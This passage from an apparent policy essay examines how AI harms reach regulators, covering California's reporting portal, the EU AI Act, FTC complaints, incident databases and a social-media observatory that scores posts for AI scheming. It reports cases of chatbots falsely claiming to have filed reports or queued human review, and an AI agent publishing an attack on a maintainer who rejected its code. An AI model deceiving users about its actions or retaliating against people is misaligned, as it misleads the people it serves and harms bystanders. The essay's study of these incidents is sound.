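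California's reporting portal is already open and takes confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the reporting system to collect the date, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally, and the reasons the incident qualifies. Our moderator would struggle to explain why the incident qualifies.

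Even a member of the public who reports a qualifying incident has no right to a reply. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. By contrast, a large developer must give monthly updates on its investigation to an employee who reports a serious danger through its internal channel. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them, but the law doesn't require them to answer.

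Outsiders won't learn much from the reports either. The law exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even state legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. The office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so an unopened report from the public may be left out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences any of these reports will have. However, the exemption applies to the state's records and doesn't stop moderators from publishing their own report the day they send it.

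#### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty formally starts on 2 August 2026, the date given in some guides, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it applies to almost nothing yet, because a July 2026 EU amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives those as the dates when the reporting duty begins.

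An AI system that marks exams and penalises pupils for writing in dialect could therefore fall under Article 73 from December 2027. A general chatbot that tells a user he is a prophet usually won't, because chatting isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

Article 55 is more useful for chatbots. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert links the form to a commitment in the EU's code of practice for such models, under which signatories agree to look for incidents in social media posts, among other places, and to make it easier for users to report them. Public posts therefore already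 count as leads under European rules, at least for serious incidents. A moderator's tally wouldn't make its 40 cases serious incidents, but a developer that followed them up might find that one of the people had been hospitalised, and would then have a serious incident to report.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a national authority under Article 85. The complaint has to concern something the Act forbids, such as manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and flattery alone may not be enough. Since July's amendment, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. After a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation, it can demand information, inspect offices, and order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. A company that defies a binding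 order faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it delays.

There is no deadline for replying to a person who complains. But if a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a suspected breach, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. A community that wants an answer would therefore do best to persuade its national authority to make such a request.

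The EU's Digital Services Act has a different channel, for *trusted flaggers*. These are organisations that a national regulator has approved because they are good at spotting illegal content and independent of the platforms. Platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers. The tally wouldn't qualify, because only organisations can become trusted flaggers, and a harmful answer in a private chat is neither a post on a platform nor necessarily illegal. But the system shows how a regulator can give outsiders a faster route without trusting them unconditionally, since an organisation that keeps sending inaccurate reports can lose its status.

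#### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The agency looks for patterns in complaints but doesn't resolve individual ones.

Most people don't go to the FTC when a chatbot harms them. Gizmodo used freedom of information law to request a year of the agency's complaints about ChatGPT, and there were 93. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites. One person's dog got sick after they followed ChatGPT's instructions for feeding a puppy. Others described delusions or an intense attachment to the chatbot. The moderators of r/accelerate banned more than 93 people for apparent delusions alone.

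The complaints that do arrive can be hard to use. In one that FedScoop (2025) published, a user accuses ChatGPT of "four escalating waves of linguistic and visual threats", including pictures of an electric chair and a noose. An official can't tell from the complaint what the user had asked for, whether the pictures exist, or whether the user was unwell at the time. The official could probably answer the first two questions by reading the conversation.

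Still, journalists were able to read these complaints by asking for them, which they can't do with the reports that Californians send to the Office of Emergency Services.

### How cases get into incident databases

Public databases don't have a legal threshold like California's, but a case usually needs press coverage to reach them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor picks out events in which AI did harm or could have. The OECD calls it a "media discourse monitor" on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. That description is accurate, and it is a reason not to treat the monitor's charts as a measure of how much harm AI does. If editors lose interest in chatbot delusions, the number of entries will fall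 even if the delusions remain just as common.

People can submit cases to the AI Incident Database directly, but it also draws heavily on the news. It is modeled on incident reporting in aviation, which US law requires of the industry, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*. When the database began, nobody was required to report AI incidents, so its editors had to find cases that someone had already written about. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) records that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026.

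Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news coverage favours stories that are novel, emotional or deadly. The delusions of 2025 had all of these qualities and got into the databases quickly. When a programming tool falsely reports saving a file, the story is dull, even if this happens to thousands of people.

Details also get lost between the original reports and the databases. In August 2026, a British project announced that it had found more than 300 cases in July of AI systems deceiving users, ignoring instructions or otherwise escaping their control. After the press reported this, the OECD's monitor recorded the whole month as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A developer couldn't investigate any of the individual cases from that entry. Other tools then reuse the databases. The tracker in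 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, which helps with sorting but can't recover cases that the press ignored.

A database could accept a moderator's tally if it had a second kind of record for counts. Each of these records would include the community, the period, the product, the number of people counted and the total number of posts that moderators handled. Editors would keep these records out of the list of incidents, since a tally of 40 people may represent 40 incidents, one or none.

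### Collecting posts about misbehaving AI agents

The July figure comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which users show an AI system misbehaving, rather than waiting for press reports. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the centre developed the method to look for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developer don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

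The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included a picture or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant the post contained clear evidence and that scheming or something like it was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake.

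| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

To remove duplicates, software grouped posts that described the same event in similar words. It then merged groups that involved the same product and action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand.

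The check against hoaxes was weaker. The researchers told the model to rate jokes, adverts and implausible stories lower, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That should catch clumsy fakes but could miss convincing ones. Links to shared chats are much harder to forge than screenshots, though they don't capture what an agent does on someone's computer. The researchers suggest contacting the people who posted if a case needs more certainty.

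The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. This is good agreement for such a vague concept. The test doesn't measure how many real cases the first filter threw away. The total also depends heavily on the minimum score of 5, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly that, and requiring a 6 would have left only 182.

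#### What the collection found

Developers would want to know about some of these cases. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user that human staff would review the user's edits to an online encyclopedia within 48 to 72 hours, and it described review queues and ticket numbers. Grok had made all of this up. ChatGPT likewise told Allan Brooks that it had filed internal reports when it had not.

The highest-scoring incident, at 8, began when an AI agent submitted code to a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. He then described the attack on his blog. He wasn't the agent's user, so a feedback button inside the product wouldn't have helped him.

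The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Growing discussion of AI therefore doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. But companies released several new agents during those months, and people may have been using agents more or getting better at documenting their faults. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

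By late August 2026 the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year, most of them posted by software developers, according to Eastern Eye. Other collections use stricter definitions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The gap is probably due more to the definitions and search methods than to the agents.

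The observatory's method suits agents because programmers notice when an agent deletes their files, and they have a screenshot. It would work poorly for delusions because a user who thinks that ChatGPT has chosen him won't post the conversation with words of alarm, so the search may not find it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss only one case involving delusions among the harms, and they learned of it from a Reuters report on a lawsuit.

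### Adverse-event reporting for AI

Medicine collects suspicions from the public more systematically. In Britain's Yellow Card scheme, patients and doctors can report a bad reaction to a medicine without showing that the medicine caused it. Drug companies have to pass on serious reports they receive. The regulator combines the reports, uses measures such as the proportional reporting ratio to find reactions reported unusually often with one drug, and investigates. It can then change the warnings on the packet or take the drug off the market.

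Dai and colleagues' proposal to pool individual reports about AI systems is similar, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection to the Yellow Card. Some psychiatrists already describe the harm in medical terms. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) uses "iatrogenic", which means caused by treatment, because many people use chatbots as therapists, and it calls for urgent regulation.

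An AI version would need a much lower threshold than California's. It could cover any suspected serious harm to a person's health after they used an AI system, whether or not the system caused it. The rule that companies must forward reports to the regulator may be the most valuable part to copy. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to forward Brooks's email about severe psychological harm, which its support staff treated as a question about settings.

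#### Objections and replies

Judging by the FTC's 93 complaints, most people won't report harm from AI systems. Regulators could still notice new harms, since this takes only enough reports to spot a problem, and drug regulators find side effects with reports from a minority of patients. But the reports can't rule harms out. Programmers report far more readily than people with delusions, so a month with few reports of delusions would be very weak evidence that they were rare.

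The observatory's figures suggest that officials could handle the volume of complaints. It started with 3.4 million posts and kept 895, about six a day, which one person could read. The sorting software could discard a strange but genuine report, so an authority should have staff read a random sample of the discarded ones, just as Park and colleagues checked Reddit comments that their software had classified as harmless.

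*Reports have no denominator.* Suppose that 40 people report delusions involving chatbot A, which has 80 million users, and 10 report them involving chatbot B, which has 5 million. A has four times as many reports, but B has 2 per million users and A has only 0.5. User numbers therefore help a lot, and an authority could require companies to supply them. But B's users may also be more inclined to complain, and to check that, the authority would need a sample of conversations from both companies.

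*AI agents could write the reports.* This objection has become much stronger in 2026. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the board to communicate during a task, not to complain, but their posts outnumbered a year of complaints to the FTC about ChatGPT by almost 200 to 1. It can also be hard to tell who wrote a post. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posts about agents resenting human instructions may have come from agents, pranksters or people telling their agents what to write.

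An authority can protect itself against fake reports by never acting on the number of reports alone. It could phone a random sample of the people who sent them and ask for the conversation, which the developer could check against its logs. That would expose invented conversations, but not real ones in which someone had coaxed the chatbot into misbehaving, so staff would need to read the whole exchange. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would stop more fakes, but it would also deter people who are afraid of being watched, and their reports are among the most important in this field. A sensible compromise would be to accept anonymous reports but count them separately.

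### Three designs

*An open public form* is the cheapest way to hear from people who don't belong to any community, including relatives. It would work best with a few required questions, a place to attach a conversation and a reference number for checking what happened to the report. California already has the portal and would mainly need to lower the threshold and require staff to review at least a sample of public reports. But an open form is also the easiest design to flood, and publicity would distort its results as it distorts forum posts.

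*A small paid panel of communities* would report every week, as a fixed set of clinics does for health authorities tracking flu. An authority might choose 30 communities of different kinds, such as product forums, support groups, hobby forums and some that don't use English. Each would send the same short count, along with the total number of posts its moderators had handled that week. The authority would learn more from a zero sent by a community that always reports than from an empty inbox on an open form, which might only mean that nobody had filled it in.

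If each community spent two hours a week on this at $20 an hour, the panel would cost 30 × 2 × 52 × $20 = $62,400 a year, probably less than the salary of the official who ran it. The authority should pay the same amount whether or not a community finds anything, because a fee per case would encourage moderators to over-report. It could also borrow from the rules on trusted flaggers and drop communities that count carelessly. Public funding would keep moderators from depending on the developers they report on, although Reddit would have to relax its ban on third-party payments. The panel's main weakness is its size, since thirty communities could easily miss a fault that affects one profession or one language. The communities that agree to join also won't be typical.

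*A power to demand the developer's data* gives regulators by far the best evidence, because the developer has the conversations. In 2025, an authority with this power could have made OpenAI compare conversations from before and after its updates to check whether the updates had made delusions more common, which outsiders could only guess.

The AI Office can already make such demands when checking whether a company complies with the AI Act. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything, and in September 2025 it did this with seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI. But an authority has to know what to ask for. It also needs experts who can judge the answer, since a developer could report a low rate by using a detector that misses most cases. The AI Office may appoint independent experts for this purpose.

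Developers may delete old conversations before anyone asks for them. An authority could use the first credible reports to order a developer to keep relevant data for a few months, and decide later whether to examine it. The AI Office has this power as well. Such an order requires much less evidence than a demand for the data itself, so it suits the vague reports that communities produce early on. However, it intrudes on the privacy of users who have asked the company to delete those conversations. The order should cover only a sample where possible, and expire automatically if the authority doesn't follow it up.

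The designs work better together because a panel or a form could supply the signal and the developer's data could test it. The authority should decide in advance what will trigger a demand for that data, for example if five panel communities report twice their usual share of cases for two weeks running, or if the form receives three documented hospitalisations involving the same product. Without a fixed trigger, the authority would be tempted to act only on cases already in the newspapers.

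Supporters of the recognition view would probably prefer the panel, because it gives communities official standing and pays them. They would accept the open form only if people who used it got a real answer. An obvious choice would be to extend the AI Office's four-month deadline for national authorities to panel communities.

Supporters of the official-duty view see the power to demand data as the essential part, and think an authority should use it routinely. If the authority waited for a signal from a forum, volunteers would still decide which harms it investigated. Supporters could accept the form as an ordinary way for consumers to complain, but they would be wary of the panel, mainly because developers might cite its quiet weeks as proof that their products were safe.

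The view that community reports should serve only as leads fits projects like the observatory, which read existing posts and ask nothing of the people who wrote them. Its supporters would also want an authority to have the power to demand data, because otherwise the leads might not get followed up. They could accept a panel if communities were free to leave at any time, but they would expect the panel to get worse at noticing new problems. Moderators who fill in the same form every week will look for the problems it lists, and in early 2025 no form would have listed people who thought they had awakened a chatbot.
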